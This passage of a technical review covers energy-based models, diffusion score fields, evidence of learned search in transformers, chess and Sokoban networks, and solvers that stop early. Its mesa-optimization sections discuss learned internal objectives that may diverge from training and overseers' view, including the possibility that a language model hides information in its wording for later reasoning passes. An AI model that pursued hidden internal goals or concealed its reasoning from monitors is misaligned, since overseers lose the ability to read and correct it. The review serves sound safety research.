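where W holds the weights and b the constants. Suppose that no unit connects to itself and that the units update one at a time. Changing unit i then changes the energy by minus its input times the change in its value. The new value has the same sign as the input, so the energy can't rise, and since there are finitely many states the network eventually stops.

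This requires symmetric weights. Two units joined by weights of 1 in both directions settle into agreement, which has the lowest energy. If the weight from the first unit to the second becomes −1, the second takes the opposite of the first while the first still copies the second, so they cycle forever.

The same weights can also define a sampler. Dai and Du describe a random version of the network in which a unit becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h)), where h is its input. In the long run this network, a Boltzmann machine, visits each state with a frequency proportional to exp(−E). The solver, not the energy function, therefore determines whether a system minimizes or samples.

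Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, tried to build an energy into a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Their model applies one block repeatedly, using the update

x ← x − η ∂E/∂g,

where x is a token's internal vector, g is a normalized version of it, and η is a matrix that training can adjust. They chose E so that its gradient closely resembles a standard transformer block.

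Each token's energy is proven to decrease eventually if η is a positive multiple of the scaling factors in the normalization step. It may rise at first because it depends on the tokens before it, and while those are still changing, the token's energy function changes too. The tokens settle in order, starting with the first. In a test with η = 1 and 30 steps on nested arithmetic problems, every trajectory ended with lower energy than it started with, though energy did not fall at every step.

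If η is unconstrained, the model need not lower the energy. Dehmamy and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that produce gradient descent don't necessarily give the best-performing models. Without normalization, the condition is looser. For small enough steps, the energy doesn't rise as long as the symmetric part of η is positive semidefinite. The rotation example fits this rule with E = ½‖z‖² and η = I − A. So an update that is not a gradient can still lower an energy, provided someone specifies the energy in advance.

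NRGPT's training requires the point its solver reaches after a fixed number of steps to match the next token. That point may be well above any minimum of the energy, so the minima are not the model's intended answers. On a large collection of web text, the validation loss was 3.467 for NRGPT, 3.454 for a similar repeated block with no energy, and 2.921 for an ordinary 12-layer model with more weights. This suggests that most of the increase in loss over the 12-layer model came from reusing one block, and that the energy added little.

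Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, started from standard attention and looked for an energy that would explain it. Attention updates a token's vector z by adding a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors h_i after multiplying them by a matrix V. The weights are proportional to exp(zᵀMh_i/T), where M combines the "query" and "key" matrices and T is a constant. They proved that this is one gradient step on the free energy

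F = −T log Σ exp(−‖z − Mh_i‖²/2T)

if V is a fixed multiple of M, and z and all the vectors Mh_i have the same length.

The symmetry condition shows why the matrices have to match. The Jacobian of the added term is VCMᵀ/T, where C is the weighted covariance of the other tokens' vectors, and it is symmetric when V is a multiple of M but not in general. As Ren and colleagues note, real transformers learn V separately, and each layer usually has its own matrices, so even if every layer were a gradient step, successive layers would be descending different functions. Their theorem shows that some choices of weights make attention a gradient step, but not that training produces those weights. A low value of F also means only that a token's vector is close to the transformed vectors of other tokens, which doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the next word well.

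Their experiments do support using the analogy to design models. Adding momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, made small language models train faster. They also point out that transformers that reuse one block fit the energy picture better, and compare these transformers with deep equilibrium models.

### Diffusion models and learned fields that are not gradients

Diffusion models are a leading way to generate images and audio. In training, people add noise to real examples, and a network learns to estimate the direction in which a noisy example becomes more probable. This vector, ∇ log p_t(x) at noise level t, is called the score. To generate an image, the solver starts from pure noise and follows the estimated scores as the noise level falls, often adding fresh noise at each step.

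The true score is a gradient by definition, with energy −log p_t(x). The network's estimate is a list of numbers, one for each component of x, and usually nothing in the design makes that list the gradient of anything. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, compared such unconstrained networks with networks that compute an energy and differentiate it. *Memory in Plain Sight* (2023) gives the energy they used:

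E(x; t) = ‖x − f(x; t)‖² / 2σ(t),

where f is an unrestricted network and σ(t) depends on the noise level. The negative gradient of this energy contains the usual pull from x toward f(x; t), plus a correction that involves the Jacobian of f. Salimans and Ho found that the energy version performed just as well with a comparable structure. Its drawback is cost, because computing the gradient takes an additional backward pass through the network, as *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) points out.

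Vuong and colleagues later measured how far unconstrained networks are from being gradients. They trained small models on handwritten digits and integrated the network's output around closed loops, which would give zero if the output were a gradient. The integrals were clearly nonzero, and so were the differences between matching off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which would also be zero for a gradient. They concluded that the networks generate images well without learning the score function.

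Other measurements suggest the departure is small. Lam and colleagues multiplied the Jacobian by a random vector from each side and compared the results, which avoids computing the full matrix. In a pretrained photograph model, they found that the antisymmetric part accounted for at most 0.66% of the Jacobian's squared size, compared with 20% in the rotation example. Since these figures are squared, 0.66% corresponds to an antisymmetric part about 8% as large as the whole Jacobian, which is modest but not negligible. In physics simulations, *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found a non-gradient part orders of magnitude smaller than that of a random field, but orders of magnitude above the numerical floor for a true gradient. These results are compatible with those of Vuong and colleagues, because small asymmetries can add up around a long loop.

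*Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) explains why the models can still work by splitting the error in the estimated score into a gradient part and a part that circulates samples without changing their density anywhere. For example, if samples are spread evenly around a circle, an error that moves each one the same distance around the circle leaves the distribution unchanged. In one of the paper's experiments, two estimates had the same total error of about 51. The one with purely circulating error produced the same distribution as an estimate with no error, while the one with gradient error missed some clusters of the data entirely. On small clothing images, the paper's estimate of the gradient part had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with FID, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the total error.

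This result is exact only for infinitely small steps. Real samplers take finite steps, and a straight step along a tangent to the circle ends slightly outside it, so a circulating error can still make the samples somewhat worse. Khelifa and colleagues mention earlier work by Chao and colleagues that found worse sampling from non-gradient fields.

A non-gradient field can't provide a consistent comparison between two answers. The Metropolis-Hastings rule needs the energy difference between the current candidate and the proposal, which Lam and colleagues calculate by adding up the score along the straight line between them. Their exact method assumes that the score is a true gradient. If it isn't, a different route could give a different acceptance probability, as the two halves of the circle gave different totals. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023)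 compared straight and curved routes over the short distances typical of proposals and found only small discrepancies. The calculated difference is therefore a reasonable approximation for nearby candidates, but it may not be for distant ones.

Networks that output an energy avoid the problem by design. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) convert a score network into an energy network and add a training objective that keeps energies consistent across noise levels. The energy still changes as the noise level falls, so a diffusion sampler does not descend one fixed function from start to finish.

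## What evidence is there that trained networks run optimizers of their own?

People chose or deliberately trained every solver described so far. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs a search nobody designed, and in 2019 it was only a theoretical possibility. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce one, but thought that inducing one at the time would probably require an artificial setup. Researchers have since found several networks that do something similar, mostly small models and game-playing programs.

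### Why training might favor search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies (rules for choosing actions). A system needs some minimum number of bits to perform well in a given situation. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them at test time by searching. Bits from training have to cover every situation the network might meet, while search applies all of its bits to the current one.

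Their toy model expresses this as a formula. Suppose the environment contains N different situations and training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Producing a network that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of those bits. Training spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits evenly over the N situations, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from search. The amount of search that training favors is

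x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x,

where f(x) cannot exceed P. If the budget has not run out at the best x, one more bit of search costs exactly N bits of training.

To illustrate with made-up values, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x². Then x* = N/2 until N reaches about 63, when the budget runs out at x = √1000, or about 31.6.

| Situations (N) | Search in each situation (x*) | Tuning for each situation | Total | Total without search |
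|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search raises the total by only 2.5%. With 100, it more than triples it.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Every situation must require a completely different policy, so that nothing learned in one helps in another. Bits from tuning and bits from search must count equally. The optimization required, f(x), must not depend on N, which Hubinger and colleagues defend by arguing that a search procedure looks much the same wherever it is applied. Training must also find the best x, which may be difficult because gradient descent makes small changes and half of a search procedure may be useless.

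That last assumption matters a lot. If any search required a fixed 500 bits on top of x², search wouldn't help until N reached about 45, where the best x would jump from 0 to about 22. A training process that moves in small steps might never make that jump. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model relies on many questionable simplifications.

They also argue from simplicity. A list of every turn in one long maze takes more space to describe than a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favors networks with short descriptions, it could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Limits on computation make this less likely, since a network that must answer quickly does better with ready-made responses. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a powerful search is hard to fit into one pass through a standard network, because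 search needs repetition and branching and the network has a fixed number of layers and no loops.

Neither argument settles what the network would search for. In the toy model, x is only an amount.

### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) found that small transformers can do it by running gradient descent in their activations, the values a network computes on the way to its output.

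In most of their experiments, a prompt contained ten example inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. A hidden linear rule connected inputs to outputs, and the rule was different in every prompt. To fit a rule y = Wx to n examples, one would minimize the average squared error, (1/2n) Σ (Wx_i − y_i)². One gradient step from W = 0 with step size η gives a prediction for the new input x of

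(η/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

An attention layer can compute exactly this if it leaves out the usual softmax normalization. It takes the dot product of the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by its input's dot product.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The dot products are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With η = 0.4 and n = 2, the prediction is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which matches the rule y = 2x. The layer computes this prediction without storing W = 2 anywhere.

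The formula shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained one-layer network with one whose weights they had set by hand to take a gradient step of the best size for this kind of task. The two networks made nearly identical predictions on 10,000 new tasks. Averaging their weights, after correcting for scale, gave a network that worked just as well. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with its updates damped, the error kept falling as it would under further gradient steps.

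The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. If the examples above were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule would still be y = 2x, but a step size of 0.4 would be far too large, and the prediction for 3 would be 24 instead of 6. Similarly, the error of both the trained layer and the hand-written layer rose quickly on inputs larger than those in training.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behavior matched a variant that also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ at each step, where X holds the inputs in the prompt and γ is a number that the researchers tuned. This corrects for the error surface being steeper in some directions than in others. Networks with the softmax and normalization steps of a standard transformer matched the variant less closely.

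In these experiments the training tasks were themselves regression problems, so training directly rewarded a good fitting procedure. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence s_1, s_2, and so on came from its own randomly chosen rule, so memorizing one rule was no help. Their hypothesis was that the network fits a linear model Φ to the sequence so far by reducing

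L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖²,

where the sum runs over the steps already seen.

To do this, a network first has to bring each item together with the one after it. The first layer of the trained networks did so, and the researchers could read the previous item almost perfectly from its output. Simple decoders predicted the next item more and more accurately in later layers. As sequences got longer, the error of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a fitting algorithm the researchers had derived mathematically. They had tuned that algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks. In networks without softmax, they could replace the 3,200 trained weights of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no performance. The paper also introduced an attention layer built to solve the fitting problem outright.

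This study's most useful result for safety may be a failure. The networks had been trained on sequences, and the researchers then gave them regression problems in the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2. Only the pairs (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2) carry information about the rule, but the first layer joined every item to its neighbor, so it also produced the meaningless pair (y_1, x_2). The networks fitted all the pairs together and predicted less accurately than the examples allowed. Adding a specially trained separator between examples reduced the problem.

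In this small but concrete case, the internal objective suited the training task and not the new one. Training had already fixed which pairs to fit and how to measure the error, so the prompt supplied only the data.

### Do pretrained language models do the same?

All of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that it shows what transformer weights can do, not what ordinary training on text produces. They tested LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on four text classification datasets.

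In one test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight labeled examples in ten different orders. Its output varied much more than it would under gradient descent on the average error, which gives the same result in any order. It also varied more than the output of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common training methods whose results can depend on order.

They also compared prompting with actual gradient descent. They fine-tuned the model on the examples from the prompt, then looked at the ten most probable next tokens in each case. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on a news classification task, and using 512 examples raised it only to 69%.

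The density of LLaMA's matrices is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Their hand-written weights would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much denser. But the construction constrains only products of matrices, as the 2022 paper points out, and two dense matrices can have a product that is mostly zeros.

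The output tests are good evidence that LLaMA does not simply imitate fine-tuning, but they are less decisive against the narrower claim that a small linear model somewhere in the activations is fitted to the prompt. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such fitting by updating only part of one layer, but acknowledge that they could not search every possible part of the network. The order test rules out exact gradient descent on the average error, but a learned fitting procedure could easily depend on order, because earlier examples in a language model cannot draw on later ones. The 2023 paper notes that simply stacking gradient-step layers in such a network produces a biased version of gradient descent.

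Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. They also concede that the version they tested, which covers every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, allows a partial test of this idea. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the policy network, which receives one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Without any external search, this network reached a rating above 2600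 on the chess site Lichess.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. It excludes those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela, the network under study, got wrong, which leaves about 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The first move doesn't involve h4, so the network's internal values for that square should matter little unless the network represents the later rook move.

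To measure this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They copied the internal values for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board, then checked how much less probable the right move became. On average, replacing the values for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 had an effect equivalent to cutting a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the values for the most important of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

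One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection out of about 1.5 million to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a probability from 50% to 18%. A simple decoder could also read the player's next move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's policy network was trained to predict how often an explicit tree search had visited each move in games the full program played against itself. The network was given only these visit counts, not the tree, so it had to learn its own way of reproducing them. But because training rewarded agreement with a search procedure, Leela provides little evidence about whether look-ahead would arise from wins and losses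 alone.

Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line does not count as search. Jenner and colleagues studied positions with one clearly best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that the network handles several possible lines, with information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The effect varied greatly from one position to another.

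Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. Sandmann and colleagues recorded the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up choosing a different one. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles, but later layers gave more weight to safe play, and the final choice was a quiet move in 68% of them. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

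Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the lost puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. If the policy network picked moves by maximizing that estimate, it would have solved nearly all of these puzzles. So look-ahead is one influence on Leela's choice, but no one has shown that a single internal score decides it.

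### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in this research learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it receives. They had no search procedure to imitate, so they are a cleaner test than Leela of whether a network can learn to plan without copying one.

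The networks are also recurrent, carrying information from one step to the next, so they can process a problem for longer than a single pass. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and also influences them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

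Extra steps help, and the network has learned to take them. At the start of some levels, it moves in circles, which gives it time to compute before it commits to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewards this behavior. They also adapted the network to much larger puzzles than those in training.

In a separate 2025 study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained simple decoders to read from the network which way it would push each box, then changed its behavior by editing that internal plan. The plans emerged at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation. The network's planning resembled a search that runs forward and backward at once.

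Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism in the weights. The network's hidden state contains maps of the board, and a high value at a square means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Connections between these maps encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a model of the game. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and places negative values at obstacles.

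This is the strongest case here for learned planning, because researchers can see how the parts fit together and the training targets didn't come from a search program. The case is still incomplete, since Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as a partial reverse-engineering. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer would also require a score for whole plans, which a way of extending paths doesn't provide by itself.

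### Planned words in language models

Evidence of planning in large language models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word.

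These interventions show that the model represented a later word and used it to shape the earlier ones. They also show that the model represented more than one candidate word at once, which is part of what a search needs. But the features might come from learned associations between rhyming words, without any step that scores complete lines and picks the best. The result shows planning over a single line of verse and doesn't establish that the model has a lasting goal.

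Language models can also search across multiple passes, because each word they write becomes input for the next pass. Millidge distinguishes a mesa-optimizer within one pass from one that forms across many, and suggests that step-by-step reasoning in text already brings out a basic form of planning. People can read such a search if the text reflects it accurately, but Millidge raises the possibility that a model could hide information in its wording for later passes to use.

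### Who sets the internal target?

The cases above mix two kinds of optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns about a network that carries a target fixed by training into every situation. When a network instead fits the examples in its prompt, anyone can change the solution it looks for by changing those examples.

| System | What it appears to aim for | Who or what set the target | What researchers have located |
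|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers on regression and sequences | Low squared error on the data in the prompt | The prompt supplies the data; training fixed the error measure and the pairing | The fitting procedure, in the weights of the simplest networks |
| Leela's policy network | Strong moves | Training, on visit counts from a tree search | Future moves, but no score that decides between lines |
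| Sokoban networks | Boxes on marked squares | The level shows the squares; training by reward made them goals | The plans and part of the procedure that builds them |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing verse | A line that rhymes | The prompt supplies the rhyme; training made the model follow it | Candidate words, but no score for whole lines |

In the simplest regression networks, researchers can write the objective as a formula and find the matching weights. Even in these networks, the formula describes the direction of the update, and the layer never computes the squared error as a number.

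In the other systems, the targets in the table are inferences from the network's behavior and training. They could be wrong, as in the earlier example of the maze with red doors. To find out, researchers would need to test the network in situations where the likely targets would lead to different behavior, or read the target from its weights.

### What counts as search?

Some of the disagreement is about how to define an optimizer. A network isn't a planner just because Ren and colleagues' energy account of attention describes it. Under the stricter definition from Hubinger and colleagues, the one-layer regression network is a borderline case, because it improves an implicit rule by following a gradient but never compares two rules.

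Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* divides the subject differently, into selection and control. A selection process can test candidates and keep the best, as a chess program does when it searches for a good move. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, has to act as events unfold and can't go back to try an alternative. Both push toward an outcome, but only selection requires a set of candidates. The two can also be combined, as when a controller uses a model of the world to compare several plans before acting. The Sokoban networks seem to do something like this, since they build plans internally during the game.

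Researchers can test for search without relying on either definition by giving a system more computation on the same problem. A search should usually benefit, while a fixed set of responses has nothing more to compute. The Sokoban networks improve with more computation, and so does the one-layer regression network when researchers repeat its layer. Leela's policy network has a fixed depth of 15 layers, so there is no direct way to run this test on it. The result matters for safety because, as Millidge argues, a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior. If one formed unnoticed inside an amortized system, people would overestimate the system's safety.

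Passing or failing such a test still doesn't show whether a network has a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network with a large stock of well-tuned responses could steer events toward an outcome, as a thermostat does, without containing a list of candidate plans for researchers to find.

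## Does the solver minimize the objective it is given, and how can one check?

Finding search inside an ordinary network takes a lot of investigation. In an energy-based model, people wrote the solver and can watch every step it takes, but its answer may not be the minimum of the energy. Many of these systems run the solver for only a few steps and are trained on the answer it reaches by then. The energy can then have its minimum in the wrong place even though the answers are right, so understanding the energy may not be enough to predict what the system will do.

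### Training through the solver

The energy E(y) = (y − m)²/2 has one parameter, m, which training can adjust. The solver starts at y = 0 and takes two gradient steps of size 0.5, and the right answer is 3. The slope is y − m, so each step halves the distance to m, and the solver ends at 0.75m. Training adjusts m until this endpoint equals 3, which gives m = 4.

| Steps at test time | Answer | Energy | Error |
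|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (as in training) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Convergence | 4 | 0 | 1 |

After the second step, the energy keeps falling while the error grows. More computation would therefore make this system's answers worse, even though the falling energy would look like progress.

If training can also change how steep the energy is, the training error doesn't even determine where the minimum is. With E(y) = c(y − m)²/2, each step multiplies the remaining distance to m by 1 − 0.5c. If c = 2 and m = 3, y reaches 3 in one step and stays there. If c = 0.5 and m = 6.86, y also reaches 3 after two steps, but further steps would move it toward 6.86. Both energies have zero training error, as does the original, so minimizing training error doesn't favor the one whose minimum is right.

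Varying the number of solver steps during training encourages the energy to have its minimum at the correct answer. If the answer must be 3 after two steps and still 3 after three, the third step can't have moved it, so the slope at 3 must be zero. This holds for any smooth energy, although a zero slope could also mean a maximum or a flat stretch. Varying the starting point also works in this example, because two steps lead to 3 from every start only if c = 2 and m = 3. A real network may not be able to satisfy all these conditions exactly. If c is fixed at 1 and training uses two steps half the time and three steps the other half, the average squared error is lowest at m ≈ 3.67, which is closer to 3 but still wrong.

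### Sampling chains that stop early

The same thing happens with random sampling. The standard way to fit an energy E to images is to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of images sampled from the model, until the two effects balance. The samples should come from the distribution exp(−E)/Z, which requires a chain long enough to converge. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used chains of only 5 to 100 Langevin steps, always starting from fresh noise, and trained as if the results were samples from that distribution.

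The method generates realistic images, although by the textbook account it should fail, and the paper calls the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". On a dataset of faces, 100-step chains scored an FID of 23.0 (lower is better), compared with 32.7 for an early generative adversarial network and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder.

Nijkamp and colleagues explain this by treating the whole chain as the model. A chain of K steps turns noise into an image, much as a K-layer network would, with the energy's gradient determining what each layer does. Training makes the chain's images match real ones on average in the features that the energy's weights respond to. After training, they keep the K-step chain but no longer treat the energy as a description of the data.

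The chain's output depends heavily on its starting noise. For example, moving gradually from one noise pattern to another produces a smooth blend of two faces. A converged chain's output would not depend on its starting noise, so this dependence is one sign that the chain works as a generator.

They also trained a separate small model for each of several chain lengths. The last column below is the product of the first and third.

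| Steps (K) | FID | Average gradient size | K × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213.1 | 7.78 | 39 |
| 10 | 182.5 | 3.85 | 39 |
| 25 | 92.1 | 1.76 | 44 |
| 50 | 68.3 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 100 | 63.8 | 0.49 | 49 |

The number of steps in the chain rises twentyfold, while that number times the average step length rises by about a quarter. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. When the added noise is weak, training adjusts the gradient so that this product roughly equals the distance from a noise image to a real one. The chain moves in a nearly straight line and ends when it has covered that distance. Training with more steps makes each step shorter, so the chain gets no closer to convergence. The worked example places m at 4 for the same reason.

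When such chains ran much longer than in training, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, with far lower energy than real photographs. The same happened with every earlier model of this kind that was examined. In two dimensions, where the true distribution was known, the short chains' samples resembled it, but the learned energy defined a density that was much too concentrated.

Better training can fix this. Carefully tuned noise and chains of 500 steps, each continued from an earlier training round, produced energies whose long-run samples were realistic images. Starting every chain from noise would have taken about 20,000 steps. So the defect comes from a training shortcut and isn't inherent in energy-based models. But the shortcut already gives good pictures, so designers who only want pictures have little reason to spend the extra computation.

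*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) describes an image model whose solver is still adjusted separately from its energy. The model is trained with 40 sampling steps and generates with 60, and the paper claims better results than unguided diffusion transformers of similar size. The step size is also changed at test time while the noise stays fixed. In an ordinary Langevin chain with small steps, doubling the step size with the noise fixed makes the long-run distribution proportional to exp(−2E) instead of exp(−E). The solver's settings then help determine which distribution the system samples from. Going from 40 steps to 60 is also too small a change to show much about where the chain would end up.

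### Energy-Based Transformers

The most ambitious recent use of training through the solver is by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. Their network takes a context and a candidate answer and outputs one number, the energy. For language, the candidate is a list of scores for about 50,000 possible next tokens. Training proceeds as follows:

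1. Draw a random candidate.
2. Compute its energy, and the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate.
3. Move the candidate a step against the gradient, and repeat for a set number of steps.
4. Compare the final candidate with the true next token, using the ordinary loss for language models, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The last step requires second-order gradients because the weights affect the answer only through the energy's gradient, which training has to differentiate again. A standard technique, the Hessian-vector product, does this without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Gladstone and colleagues still estimate that each solver step takes about 3.3 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer's training step, so two steps take about 6.7 times as much.

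The paper uses this method because the usual alternative raises the energy of wrong answers one sample at a time, and the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the size of the answer. At test time the solver can take extra steps. It can also start from several random candidates and keep the one that ends with the lowest energy, which the paper calls self-verification.

There are two variants, S1 and S2. S2, built to benefit from extra computation, applies the loss only after the last step, as in the list above. Many of the scaling comparisons use S1, which applies the loss after every step and gives the network the step number as an extra input. Because the energy can depend on the step number, each step can descend a different function, so an S1 model has no single energy for the solver to minimize. Results from S1 support the design as a way to train networks, but they are poor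 evidence about minimizing one fixed objective.

In language and video, the models improved with scale up to 35% faster than a standard transformer recipe, though their advantage per unit of computation was slight. On unfamiliar text, extra steps and self-verification together improved perplexity by up to 29%. The standard transformer gained nothing, but it could not run extra passes on a single token. In another comparison, the energy-based model had slightly higher perplexity on its training text (33.4 versus 31.4) but lower perplexity on three of four other datasets, including grade-school math (43.3 versus 49.6).

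It beat a diffusion transformer by 3.7 decibels at denoising images with more noise than in training, using 3 passes through the network instead of 300.

The largest models had about 800 million weights, so the prediction that the approach would outperform the alternatives at the scale of leading language models is an extrapolation. The approach also failed on tasks with many right answers. When generating images from captions, the models often produced blurs. Gladstone and colleagues suspect that training gives the objective a single basin covering all the images that fit a caption, with its minimum near their average.

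### What the ablation shows about the energy

S2 training uses four techniques to shape the energy. It varies the step size, varies the number of steps between two and three, adds Langevin noise, and keeps a replay buffer of earlier candidates so that some runs continue from where others stopped. Gladstone and colleagues removed each technique in turn and measured how much perplexity improved with extra computation on Dyck Languages, a test of closing nested brackets that looks very different from the training text.

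| Training recipe | Gain from extra steps | Gain from extra steps plus self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| No random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| No random step sizes | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| No Langevin noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Extra steps slightly hurt results without random step sizes and have no effect without a random number of steps. They should help in every row if low energy meant a good answer regardless of how the solver reached it. This roughly matches the worked example, since training on one fixed schedule doesn't require the energy to be accurate beyond that schedule. The paper also reports that training with a smaller step size produced larger gradients, and vice versa, which fits the example because the energy's steepness again adapts to the solver.

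The row without noise is harder to interpret because extra steps help most there, but self-verification adds nothing. Gladstone and colleagues think that without noise, training explores only the direct route to the answer and leaves the rest of the energy poorly defined. If so, the energy is useful for optimizing along that route but unreliable for comparing candidates. Alternatively, the candidates may all end in the same place, which would be a good sign and would leave self-verification with nothing to choose between. Measuring how far apart the candidates end up would help distinguish these explanations.

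I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, which come from one benchmark and one random seed.

Each percentage is also relative to the same model's result with the fewest steps, so a model with a poor first answer has more room to improve. Still, the pattern suggests that energies depend on their solvers to varying degrees, and that the training recipe strongly affects how much.

### Does joining the verifier to the generator remove adversarial answers?

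When one network proposes answers and a separate one scores them, a long enough search tends to find bad answers that score well. Gladstone and colleagues claim that putting both roles in one network "resolves scalability and adversarial issues". A reasonable argument for this is that training runs the solver against the energy, so if the solver reaches a bad answer with low energy, the loss corrects it.

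However, that correction covers only the points the solver reaches in two or three steps from the starting points used in training. The same function also guides the search and scores the result, so an error in it can distort both.

Their own evidence supports a weaker claim. They compared keeping the best of 10 candidates with keeping the best of 2. In models with less training, 10 candidates were sometimes worse than 2, probably because the larger set was more likely to include a bad answer with low energy. The problem shrank with more training data. Ten candidates is a small search, so this result shows improvement under light optimization but doesn't show that the problem is gone. In a separate test, the benefit of self-verification grew with training on Dyck Languages, but they did not see the same trend on other benchmarks.

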